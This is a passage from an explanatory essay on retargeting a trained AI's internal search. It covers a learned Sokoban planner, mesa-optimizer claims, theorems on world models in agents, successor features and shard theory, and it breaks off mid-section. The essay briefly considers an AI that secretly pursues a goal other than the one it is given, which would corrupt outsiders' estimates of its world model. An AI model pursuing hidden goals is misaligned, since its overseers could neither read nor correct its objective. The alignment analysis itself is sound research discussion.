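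Routes stop at walls and targets because other weights put negative values there, which cancel the growth. These negative values also let the network abandon a bad route. An extension kernel multiplies its input by a positive weight, so it spreads negative values along a route as well as positive ones. In one 20 by 20 level, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route, weakening it as far as the last fork, and an alternative route then grew from there to the box. When the researchers forced the values at that wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

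Usually more than one route survives, and the network has to select one. Among the channels that store the near future, those for different directions suppress each other at every square, so the strongest soon shuts off the rest. In the example, "down" and "right" start out about equally strong at the box, but the kernels slightly favor "down", so the right-then-down route disappears. When the researchers deleted the kernels connecting the two channels, both routes stayed active. A separate group of long-term channels is not subject to this suppression, so the network can store a later push over a square that another box will cross first.

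Finally, the network turns the box's route into moves for the player. The player must stand above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies the "down" route for boxes into a channel for the player, shifted up by one square. Other channels pick out the move at the player's current position and broadcast it across the board, and a small output network reads the action from them. By editing the broadcast channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the network take a different action 99.7% of the time.

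Nobody gave this network the rules of Sokoban, but its extension kernels encode one of them, that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. The negative values at walls encode another. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the state of the world. It corresponds to part of *M* in the planning formula. The kernels that encode the pushing rule also build the route, and the network does not appear to have a separate component that predicts what the whole board will look like after a plan.

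### How far the finding extends

Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more DRC networks, each trained from a different random start. All four had similar path channels and extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all contest. So, at least for this design, the solution recurs across training runs. In the original network, the contest was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

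Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. A ResNet passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, so repeated use of the same weights may not be necessary for planning, though it may still help. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, a ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, while the DRC solved 76.6%. Bush and colleagues have preliminary results for a DRC network in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

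Earlier, in 2024, Jenner and colleagues found signs that Leela, a chess network that plays better than any human, looks a few moves ahead internally. Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate whether Leela can plan more generally. A network could represent a likely continuation because it recognizes the position, without developing alternatives and discarding the bad ones. The Sokoban studies are stronger evidence of search because they tracked competing routes inside the network, including those that failed.

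In October 2026, Du and Chung gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*). Without web access, the agents recovered on average 75.8% of the main findings of Bush and colleagues. They did best at finding where the network represents future moves, and never discovered that routes grow from both ends. This is weak confirmation of the original results, because Chung is an author of both papers and the models behind the agents are recent enough that those results may have been in their training data.

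All the detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a small world that suits the network unusually well. The whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and a push moves a box to a neighboring square, a change that a small kernel can express. Bush and colleagues think Sokoban is especially well suited to search from both ends because it has obvious places to start and end a route. There is no comparable board for planning a business trip or a research project. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures and games may lead to quite different algorithms.

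Their account of the DRC network is incomplete too. It doesn't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the chosen route for no visible reason. The planner also has trouble with long routes, because its representation of a route weakens as the route gets longer. The original network fails on a simple zigzag level once the board is larger than 15 by 15.

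### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues had no example of a mesa-optimizer when they defined the term in 2019. Taufeeque and colleagues believe they have found one, citing the network's planning process and what they regard as a learned value function, which rates possible actions. They interpret the values in the path channels as this function because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the strongest direction.

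A mesa-optimizer, in the strict sense, needs an explicit objective as well as a search. The evidence for the search is good, since several routes exist at once, compete, and disappear when they fail. The objective is harder to find. A path channel's value records how strongly a route has grown, which correlates with the route's quality but does not rate where the route leads. The researchers acknowledge that the values do not behave like an ordinary estimate of future reward and that the competition between directions has built-in biases. So there is good evidence that the network is a learned planner, but weaker evidence that it is a strict mesa-optimizer with the explicit objective that retargeting depends on.

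### Could this planner serve another goal?

The network already accepts new goals in one respect, because it takes the destination as an input, as the maze heuristic that ignores walls does. The targets are in different places in every level, and the network plans routes to wherever they are. It can also handle levels with five or six boxes after training on levels with four.

But every level has the same kind of goal, moving boxes onto targets, and no single part of the network encodes it. The kernels that process the board image encode part of it by starting routes at the boxes, the targets and the player. The signals that stop a route at a target encode another part, as does the step that converts box routes into moves for the player. The table separates the researchers' findings from what they seem to imply for changing the goal, which the experiments did not attempt.

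| Part of the network | What Taufeeque and colleagues show | What a new kind of goal would need (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels that process the board image | They start routes beside boxes, targets and the player | New weights for whatever else should count as an end point |
| Plan extension kernels | They lengthen routes one square at a time | No change, if the goal still involves moving along routes |
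| Stopping signals | They end routes at targets and walls | A change at targets, none at walls |
| Winner-takes-all kernels | They keep the strongest route | A different contest, if strength no longer tracks what people want |
| Copying into the player's channels | It turns box routes into the player's moves | A change, if the goal is not about boxes |

The network would be easier to retarget to some goals than to others. To get a box onto an ordinary floor square, engineers could try to write a false target into the channels that mark targets, but they would also have to override the kernels that start routes directly from the image. If the network then pushed a box to that square, it would have something like an objective slot, though one that could hold only locations for boxes. Making the player walk to a corner and leave the boxes alone would be harder, because the planner would have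 no route to start from that corner. The extension kernels might still be useful, but engineers would have to rebuild much of what surrounds them.

The network's tendency to choose short routes is a clearer case of a compiled objective. Training penalized each step by 0.1, so a planner with an explicit objective could subtract 0.1 for every step in a candidate plan and compare the totals. In A*, the term *g* adds up these step penalties, and a programmer could make the search avoid certain squares by raising the penalty for entering them. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the path channels. All routes grow at about the same speed, so the shortest one usually connects first and then suppresses the others.

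The researchers tested this explanation in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They preloaded both routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the 13-square route, which reached the target with higher activation because it ran straight. This choice took six extra pushes, which lowered the reward by 0.6 under the training rule. When the researchers left the long route three squares short and the short route two, the network chose the short one. The network therefore favors whichever route connects first and most strongly, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest.

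No number in the path channels represents a penalty for each step, so engineers could not weaken the network's preference for short routes by lowering one. They would have to alter how routes grow, which would also affect how well the planner works. Engineers can adjust the planner's power more easily than its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, which enabled it to solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25. The routes reached further but still led from boxes to targets.

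Bush and colleagues conclude that the network learned a "domain-specific planning algorithm" fitted to Sokoban. Rohin Shah similarly expected trained systems to use search closely tuned to the training task, although he predicted a minor role for it and here it plays a leading one. The result also fits the training, which in every level rewarded only getting boxes onto targets. A network trained to pursue many kinds of goal might have learned to keep the goal separate from the planner, but nothing in the Sokoban training required this.

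## Which kind of world model the proposal needs

The Sokoban network's weights encode how a pushed box moves, but the network apparently has no component that predicts the whole board after a plan is carried out. Whether those weights count as a world model depends on how one defines the term, and researchers use it loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term covers predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world.

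Someone who claims that a trained system has a world model could mean any of four things, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The dynamics are recoverable. An outsider who watches or questions the system can work out how its environment changes.
2. Facts are decodable. An outsider can read facts about the environment from the system's activations.
3. The planner uses predictions. The system predicts what would follow from a plan, and chooses plans by those predictions.
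4. The predictions include the target. The predicted outcomes contain the alignment target, or contain terms from which the system can compute it.

Wentworth's proposal needs predictions that include the target. In the formula, *U* scores *M*(*s*, *p*), the outcome the model predicts for a plan, so two plans can get different scores only if their predicted outcomes differ.

Suppose a household robot plans by predicting where every object in the kitchen will end up, while a separate language component represents whether the owner has agreed to something. Engineers might find "the owner agreed" in the robot's activations, but they could not connect it directly to the planner. In the planner's predictions, throwing out the owner's old letters and filing them differ only in where the letters end up. The engineers would have to build a new part that works out from the positions of objects whether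 the owner would have agreed, and any errors in that part would become errors in the objective.

### A thermostat, a table and a board game

Simple systems show how far apart these meanings are. The verdicts in the table are inferences from how each system works.

| System | Recoverable dynamics | Decodable facts | Planner uses predictions | Predictions include the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Room temperature | No | No |
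| Table of good moves for many goals | Yes | Only its inputs | No | No |
| Othello network | In part | The board | Not shown | Not shown |
| Planning maze agent with a concept of doors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the target is a door |

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting. It follows the same rule in a drafty hall and in a small insulated bedroom, so the rule contains no information about how fast either room warms up. The current temperature can be decoded from its sensor, and turning its dial changes the goal without changing the mechanism. So a system can have a goal that is easy to replace even if it predicts nothing.

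The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, shows under strong assumptions that a controller which minimizes the disorder of its environment must act deterministically. The theorem is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) rejects that reading. A controller that takes the same action in every state is deterministic without modeling anything.

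A table that lists one good chess move for every position contains no predictions about what happens next. If it instead lists a move for each combination of position and goal, users can switch it between the listed goals as easily as they can switch a planner. Nobody could tell the two apart by playing against them, but only the planner contains anything that engineers could reuse for a goal missing from the table.

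In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network on records of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces, and found that they could decode the state of the board from the network's activations. Richens and colleagues distinguish this kind of representation from a predictive model, which gives the probability of each next state for each action. The decoded board corresponds to *s*, the current state in the formula, not to *M*. The network has to output a legal next move, which doesn't require forecasting the board five moves later.

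### A theorem about agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues prove that the environment's dynamics can be recovered from any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, whatever the agent's architecture or training. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the probabilities of moving between states are fixed and the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and what has happened so far.

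A goal in the theorem is a list of steps, such as "eventually reach state *s* and take action *a*, then be in state *s′* at the next moment". It can also be several lists joined by "or", in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest list. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. Let *P* be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then compute an estimate *P̂* that satisfies, for *n* greater than 1,

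|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that one square of a maze is slippery, so that a step to the right succeeds 7 times in 10 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can move up first and then succeed at most *k* times in ten attempts at the slippery step, or it can move down first and then succeed more than *k* times. The agent can always walk back for another attempt, so the two bets differ only in their odds, and its first move shows which one it chose.

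If *k* is 6, the "at most" bet wins 35% of the time and the "more than" bet 65%, so the best agent moves down. If *k* is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, and it moves up. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The outsider repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state until the whole transition function is known. A less competent agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

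A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, with two steps for each attempt and one for the opening move. For an optimal agent, the formula limits the error on the slippery step to 0.145 at that depth and to 0.046 with 100 attempts. Greater depth can also compensate for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would still reveal the probability to within 0.05 if it did so on goals up to depth 1,681.

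The bound is weak for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound after 100 attempts is about 0.003, three times the event's probability, so an agent can meet the standard while treating the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues show that no procedure can extract even partial information about the transition probabilities from an agent that looks only one step ahead, meaning one that is optimal for all goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. For example, to reach the next square in one step, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there. Stepping right might be the best choice whether it works 70% of the time or 99%.

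They also tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. So the result seems to hold even when agents fail on some goals, at least in an environment this small.

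### Why recoverable dynamics are not enough

Richens and colleagues say they have proved the existence of a model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". An agent that acts from a lookup table shows the difference. Their proof uses only a small set of goals, the bets described above. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 bets for each combination and a fixed starting point, a table of 200,000 opening moves covers every bet. The agent also needs directions from each state to every other, which take another 20 × 19 = 380 entries. This agent would be optimal on all the bets, and an outsider could recover the environment's dynamics from its policy, but it would never predict the outcome of a plan.

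Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the bets require little planning. He extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that always tossed a coin between the two bets would achieve half the best success rate and reveal nothing. He also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, and to simpler goals with only two alternatives. In his proof for partly hidden environments, an agent can place its bet with the first move and then move at random, because it will eventually return to the right state. It only has to understand how to calculate which bet is more likely to win. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking too long.

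Richens and colleagues argue that because the policy is a function of the activations, the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model. This seems too strong if it means that the model can be read from the activations whenever the agent acts. While the agent pursues one goal, its activations only have to determine the next action. The full set of probabilities emerges from its responses to thousands of different goals, and it could be spread across the weights in a form that no single decoder would find.

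The theorem does give indirect support for a planner. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could cover them all. An agent that handled such a range would have to compute its answers, and an obvious way to do that is to predict the results of candidate plans. This is Wentworth's argument from compactness again, and it is open to the same objections.

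### What a goal input gives the proposal

The agents in the theorem take their goal as an input, so a user can retarget them by supplying a different goal, without examining their internals. They also handle many kinds of goal, whereas the Sokoban network only moves boxes onto targets.

However, someone has to state the goal as a set of states and actions. If the states described people's lives in enough detail, the set of states that are good for people would be a valid goal, and the agent would pursue it competently. But nobody can write out that set, which is why Wentworth wants to use the AI's own concept of what is good for people. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent has this concept, because the agent only needs to recognize the members of whatever set it receives.

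Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the environment's real state, even when the agent cannot see it, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. He points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the dynamics at all. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the dynamics. Training often rewards what someone can observe, so the observation-based version may be closer to practice, but it guarantees less about the hidden variables that people care about.

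The extraction also depends on the agent pursuing the goal it is given. Richens and colleagues present their result as the missing third case alongside planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure finds the model from a policy and a goal. An AI that secretly pursued a different goal, which is the kind of AI retargeting is meant for, would choose between bets according to that goal, so the estimates could be wrong.

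A variant of the result recovers the agent's own picture of the world, even if that picture is mistaken, by assuming that the agent performs well according to its own model rather than in reality. This is closer to what engineers would want, since the planner works with the agent's picture and not with the truth, but it assumes that the agent has such a model.

Engineers could also run their own planner on the recovered model, so they would not need to find one inside the AI. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective. Using their own planner would avoid the proposal's first two assumptions, but the engineers would still have to define the objective in terms of the model's states.

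An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, about agents that cope with changes in their environment, suggests which terms a learned model will contain. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition. If an agent can control some quantity despite many kinds of disturbance, it must have learned what influences that quantity, what influences those influences, and so on. By the same reasoning, an agent has no need to model things that never affect the quantity it trained on. Whether its model includes human values would then depend on whether they affected its training objective.

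### Models that are accurate only in places

The theorem as stated requires one failure rate, δ, to hold for every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions using only the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1 it fails more often than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore expect agents to understand some parts of their environment well and others badly, and they measure accuracy one transition at a time.

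Their bets are slightly different. The agent chooses between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1 successes in *n* attempts. A perfect agent switches when *P* passes (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so the bets locate *P* within an interval of width 1/(*n* + 1). For a transition on which the agent passes their test, with δ below 0.5, the error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

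With *n* = 100, they report an upper limit of 0.67% on the error, compared with 5.31% from the bound of Richens and colleagues. The second term doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so the improvement is limited to agents that rarely fail and goals of moderate depth. The test also needs the true value of *P* as a reference, so it works only in environments that people already understand. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model under which the same behavior counts as competent.

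One of their experiments resembles retargeting. They built an agent that uses A* to plan routes through a maze of 625 squares, with an incomplete model learned from experience. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. They then gave the same planner and model a new goal, with a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

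This agent had a reusable planner and a goal that was easy to change, but it failed because its world model was inaccurate in the situations the new goal led it to. An AI retargeted to human values could fail in the same way if its training goals never required it to accurately predict the situations that matter for those values. Lu and colleagues designed their agent as a planner, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often trained networks have this problem.

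### Good predictions without the expected concepts

A network can also predict well without the concepts that people use to explain the same events. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on mass and distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

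Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although it should have learned the force easily if it had organized its predictions around the quantities in Newton's laws.

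To see what rule the model was following, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not include the distance between the bodies. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

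Vafa and colleagues obtained a similar result for Othello. They trained networks on 20 million games, and about 90% of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. They then trained each network on many small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position, and usually distinguish games that lead to different ones.

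On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical network without the Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello training improved the other four types of network on the first measure but made them worse on the second.

The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered as much of the board as its original task required.

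This result and the finding that the board is decodable from an Othello network's activations can both be right if the network uses the board to find legal moves but doesn't readily use it for anything else. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions of a position may be decodable from the same activations, and that a decoder cannot show which of them the network uses. Researchers who decode a board usually also edit it in the activations, to check that the network's moves change as if the position had changed.

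These are small networks that learned a single task, and predicting an orbit doesn't require the concept of force. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton (2026)* investigates why the transformer did not recover it. A system trained on a wider range of tasks might need the concept of force and therefore learn it.

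Suppose engineers gave the orbit network a planner and wanted to use it to keep a spacecraft where gravity is weakest. The network could predict where every body would be, but it would have no usable concept of force to put in the slot. The engineers could instead use Newton's formula to calculate the force from the predicted motion. Nobody has a formula that calculates human values from the positions of objects, so to target human values, the engineers would need a model that already contains the concept.

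## An objective that can be replaced separately from the planner

Retargeting the search requires an objective slot, a part of the system that sets what the planner aims at and that engineers can change without disturbing the rest. Without one, a system could have a capable planner and a good concept of human values, but engineers would have no way to connect the two. Because no part of a trained network is labeled "goal", the most useful way to define a slot is by what happens when someone changes it.

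### What counts as a slot

A part of a system is an objective slot for a range of goals if engineers can set it to any goal in that range with three results:

1. The system pursues the new goal, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.
2. For any given state and plan, it predicts the same outcome as before.
3. It is about as good at the new goal as it was at the old one, allowing for how hard each goal is.

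A planner chooses the plan *p* that maximizes *U*(*M*(*s*, *p*)). Retargeting replaces the objective *U* and leaves the world model *M* and the maximization unchanged. The model's predictions for any given plan should therefore stay the same, even if the planner now chooses a different plan. A robot switched from fetching coffee to sweeping floors should expect a different afternoon for itself, but it should still predict the same splash from dropping the cup.

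Cruder edits can produce one or two of these results. If engineers erased the concept of red from a red-seeking maze agent, it would stop seeking red, but it would also stop predicting which routes end at something red. If they locked its steering to the left, its predictions would survive, but it would no longer pursue anything. To check whether an edit preserved the agent's skill, they could divide the length of its route by the length of the shortest one, before and after the edit. If the agent took 11 steps before the edit where 10 would do, and does about as well afterward, it has kept its skill. If it now takes 40 steps, part of the old goal was probably outside the part they edited, for instance in the agent's guesses about which routes to consider.

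The range of objectives a planner can be given also matters. A thermostat's dial can only be set to a temperature. Likewise, a robot that can be sent to any of a hundred locations may still be unable to take "what the user intends" as its objective.

### Beliefs that look like goals

Suppose a robot wants a prize that it believes is in the east room of a building. Engineers change some numbers inside it, and it walks west. They may have changed its goal, or they may have changed its belief about where the prize is. In the formula, that belief is part of *s*, the current state, and changing it alters the robot's route but not its goal. The engineers might also have created a habit of turning west, without changing the belief or the goal. Two tests distinguish these cases.

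| What the edit changed | The west door is locked and the detour starts to the east | The prize is lying in the corridor on the way west |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about where the prize is | Takes the detour | Picks up the prize |
| Goal, now "be in the west room" | Takes the detour | Walks past the prize |
| Habit of turning west | Stays at the locked door | Walks past the prize |

The difference matters because new evidence can correct a belief. A robot with an edited belief will reach the west room, see no prize, and start looking elsewhere. If engineers edited a belief that they had mistaken for a goal, their AI would seem to have a new goal until it learned the truth, and then it would go back to acting as it did before.

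Some goals depend on beliefs by design. An assistant that wants whatever its user wants will act differently once it learns that the user prefers tea, even though its goal is the same. If the target is user intention, engineers would want the slot to hold "what the user wants" and let the assistant learn what that is. If they put "make tea" in the slot, the assistant would keep making tea after the user asked for coffee.

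### Compiled objectives and shards

A system with a compiled objective has a goal, but the goal isn't stored in a separate part that could be replaced. For example, the Sokoban network prefers short routes because of the way its routes grow, so engineers could not change that preference without also changing how it plans.

A system might also have many goals, each activated by different situations. Shard theory describes such a system. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, mainly to explain how people come to have values. When an action leads to reward, learning strengthens the computations that produced the action. A shard is a group of computations strengthened by similar rewards, and it is active mainly in situations like those in which the rewards occurred. A child who has often enjoyed juice develops a shard that steers the child towards juice when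 some is nearby. Once the child can plan, the same shard can make the child favor plans for getting juice from another room.

Whether such a system has a slot depends on how the shards influence its choices. They might each score the predicted outcome of a plan, with the planner using the weighted total:

*U* = *c*₁(*s*) *u*₁ + *c*₂(*s*) *u*₂

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the scores from two shards, and the weights *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on the situation. Suppose a delivery robot has one shard for making deliveries, with a weight of 1 everywhere, and another for charging its battery, with a weight of 0.2 on the street and 3 near a charger. Engineers could still replace the whole total, so the place where the planner reads it is a slot. But if they tested the robot only on the street, they might find and replace only the delivery shard. The robot would then seem to have a new goal until it came near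 a charger.

If the shards trigger actions directly, or determine which plans the system generates, there is no total to replace, and engineers would have to find and change each shard. Turner and others later looked for context-dependent goals in a maze-solving network.

### Successor features

In one kind of reinforcement learning agent, the slot is a short list of numbers that anyone can read. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to switch quickly between tasks when the environment stays the same and only the reward changes. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum:

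*r* = *φ* · *w*

The list *φ* describes the step by its features, such as whether the agent has just reached an apple or a bell. The list *w* gives the value of each feature. To choose an action, the agent needs *Q*, the total reward it can expect after that action, with later rewards counting for less. Since *w* is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*

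The successor features *ψ* are the expected totals of each feature if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy, again with later steps counting for less. The predictions are in *ψ* and the goal is in *w*.

Suppose that going left reaches an apple in one step, going right reaches a bell in two, and the task ends at either. Suppose also that a feature reached at step *k* has weight 0.9 to the power *k*. (Barreto and colleagues give the first step full weight, which would rescale all the values without changing any choice.) Then *ψ* is (0.9, 0) for left and (0, 0.81) for right.

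With *w* = (1, 0), left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0, so the agent goes left. With *w* = (0, 1), left is worth 0 and right is worth 0.81, so it goes right. If it values both objects equally, it goes to the apple, which is closer, but it switches to the bell if a bell is worth more than about 1.11 apples. With *w* = (−1, 0), it goes right to avoid the apple. Changing the weights changes the choice, while the predictions in *ψ* stay the same.

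A system that stored only the finished values for the apple, 0.9 for left and 0 for right, would go left just as reliably, but it would have no record that going right leads to the bell. It would store the same 0 if going right led to a dead end. To make this system seek the bell, someone would have to supply the 0.81 or let it learn again. In a large environment, that could mean replacing millions of stored values, whereas the first agent needs only two new weights.

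### What the weights cannot change

The predictions in *ψ* depend on the policies the agent has learned. The figure of (0, 0.81) for going right is correct only if the agent continues to the bell after its first step. An agent that had learned only to fetch the apple would turn around and reach it on the third step, so its *ψ* for going right would be (0.729, 0). If engineers set *w* to (0, 1), left and right would both be worth 0, so the agent would have no reason to go right, even though it has a feature for bells and the bell is two steps away. A planner with an accurate world model could work out the route.

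Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing *ψ* for several policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the result is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from approximation errors. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. Without approximation errors, the loss is at most

2*φ*ₘₐₓ*d* / (1 − *γ*)

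where *φ*ₘₐₓ is the greatest length of a feature vector, *γ* is the discount (0.9 in the example), and *d* is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones for which the agent has learned a policy. If an agent that knows only the apple policy must seek the bell, *d* is √2 and the limit is about 28, which is useless, because the agent can't lose more than 1. If the new weights are (1, 0.01), the limit is 0.2. The guarantee is therefore informative only for goals close to those in training. This resembles the dispute over heuristics, where the doubt was also about distant goals.

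The weights also cannot represent a goal that depends on something outside the features. If the agent's features cover apples and bells but not who owns them, no choice of *w* will stop it from taking someone else's apple. Even some goals about apples and bells are impossible, because the reward is a weighted sum of the features. "An apple or a bell, but not both" would need its own feature. Barreto and colleagues point out that their formula can represent any reward, because the reward itself could be one of the features. But that only helps someone who can still choose the features, and engineers who retarget a trained system have to use the ones it already has.

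In one of their experiments, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal while collecting or avoiding three kinds of object, whose values changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, the agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of agents that reused old policies in a different way, and those agents earned about twice as much as ordinary learners. The method worked even when the agents had to learn the features from the first 20 tasks.

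In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 target positions also improved at reaching 8 others it had never trained on. But the researchers had supplied the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, so the arm did not have to learn the concepts needed for its new goals.

People designed the slot in these agents, as they do in value learning systems, so the results show only that a slot is useful, though they also suggest when training might produce one. Barreto and colleagues compare the changing weights to an animal's desire for water or food, which depends on whether it is thirsty or hungry. The animal benefits from knowing where the water is even when it wants food. If the reward never changes, a system benefits less from keeping its predictions separate from its goal, and storing only the final values takes less space.

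### The outermost call

A planner that calls itself on subproblems has many goals at once, and Wentworth wants engineers to replace only the goal of the outermost call. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah questioned whether a system that uses search as a subroutine has such a goal. He did not see how it could count as a mesa-optimizer or what its mesa-objective would be.

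He argued that in such a system, most of the alignment work would be in the part that formulates the subgoals. He asked whether Wentworth wanted to "chop that part off" and put a fixed concept such as human values in its place. He also wondered why, if the AI would still be capable after that, training had not already done the same with a fixed concept of reward.

Wentworth replied that the planner sets many of its own subgoals by calling itself. Suppose an AI's outermost goal is to open a shop on Monday. To do that it needs stock, and to get stock it needs a van. If engineers changed the subgoal "hire a van" to "hire a boat", the planner would still have the goal of getting stock, so it would find that a boat doesn't help and go back to hiring a van. If they changed the outermost goal, the planner would work out new subgoals to match.

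This explains where the subgoals would come from, but it only partly answers Shah's question about training. Training may have fixed a single outermost goal, which engineers could replace with little loss of competence. Or the part that sets goals may have learned a great deal. In an assistant, it might work out from a request what kind of help the user wants, which risks to check and when to stop. If engineers replaced it with a fixed concept, the planner would have to derive all of this from the concept, and the assistant might become much less competent.

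The outermost goal could also be hard to find. A language model that reasons at length uses the same weights throughout, so the goals of different calls might occupy the same activations one after another. If engineers held those activations at "human values" the whole time, they would also overwrite the planner's subgoals, such as hiring a van. They would need to find where the system stores its outermost goal while it works on subgoals. One clue would be the goal it returns to each time it finishes a subgoal. Shah was also unsure where the concepts would be in Wentworth's design, and thought this might make retargeting harder.

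### Retargeting a person

Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether engineers who fully understood an adult's brain and could edit it would find it easy to retarget that person's search. Wentworth thought they would, and pointed out that people already take on almost arbitrary tasks, as his colleague did at work.

This is good evidence that people have a planner that accepts many subgoals, but weaker evidence that they have a slot for the outermost goal. An employer who assigns a task changes what an employee believes the job requires, which is similar to changing the believed position of the prize. The employee does the task because it serves something they already wanted, such as a salary or the success of the project, and may stop if the salary stops.

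Wentworth expects that if engineers fixed a person's search on one target, that person would pursue it single-mindedly. How single-minded they would be depends on how much of their behavior comes from planning. If most of it is habit, they would drive, cook and chat much as before, and only their deliberate plans would serve the new goal. If shard theory is right, older wants such as hunger and loyalty might still compete with the new goal. And if search plays only a minor role, as Shah expected, replacing its goal would change less than Wentworth supposed.

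### Why behavior does not reveal the objective

Engineers could find an AI's objective more easily if they could first infer it from the AI's behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that they can't do this without further assumptions. The paper is about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. It describes an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns reward functions into policies. A pair fits the agent's policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return *π*.

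Observing the agent for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of its policy. Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no decision, so observers don't need to detect it. If agents always act optimally, observers can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity by watching them in enough environments, but this doesn't work if the agents may be irrational in unknown ways.

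The table gives four descriptions, adapted from Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions, of an agent that goes to red things in mazes. All four predict the same steps in every maze. The last column shows what would happen under each description if engineers replaced the objective.

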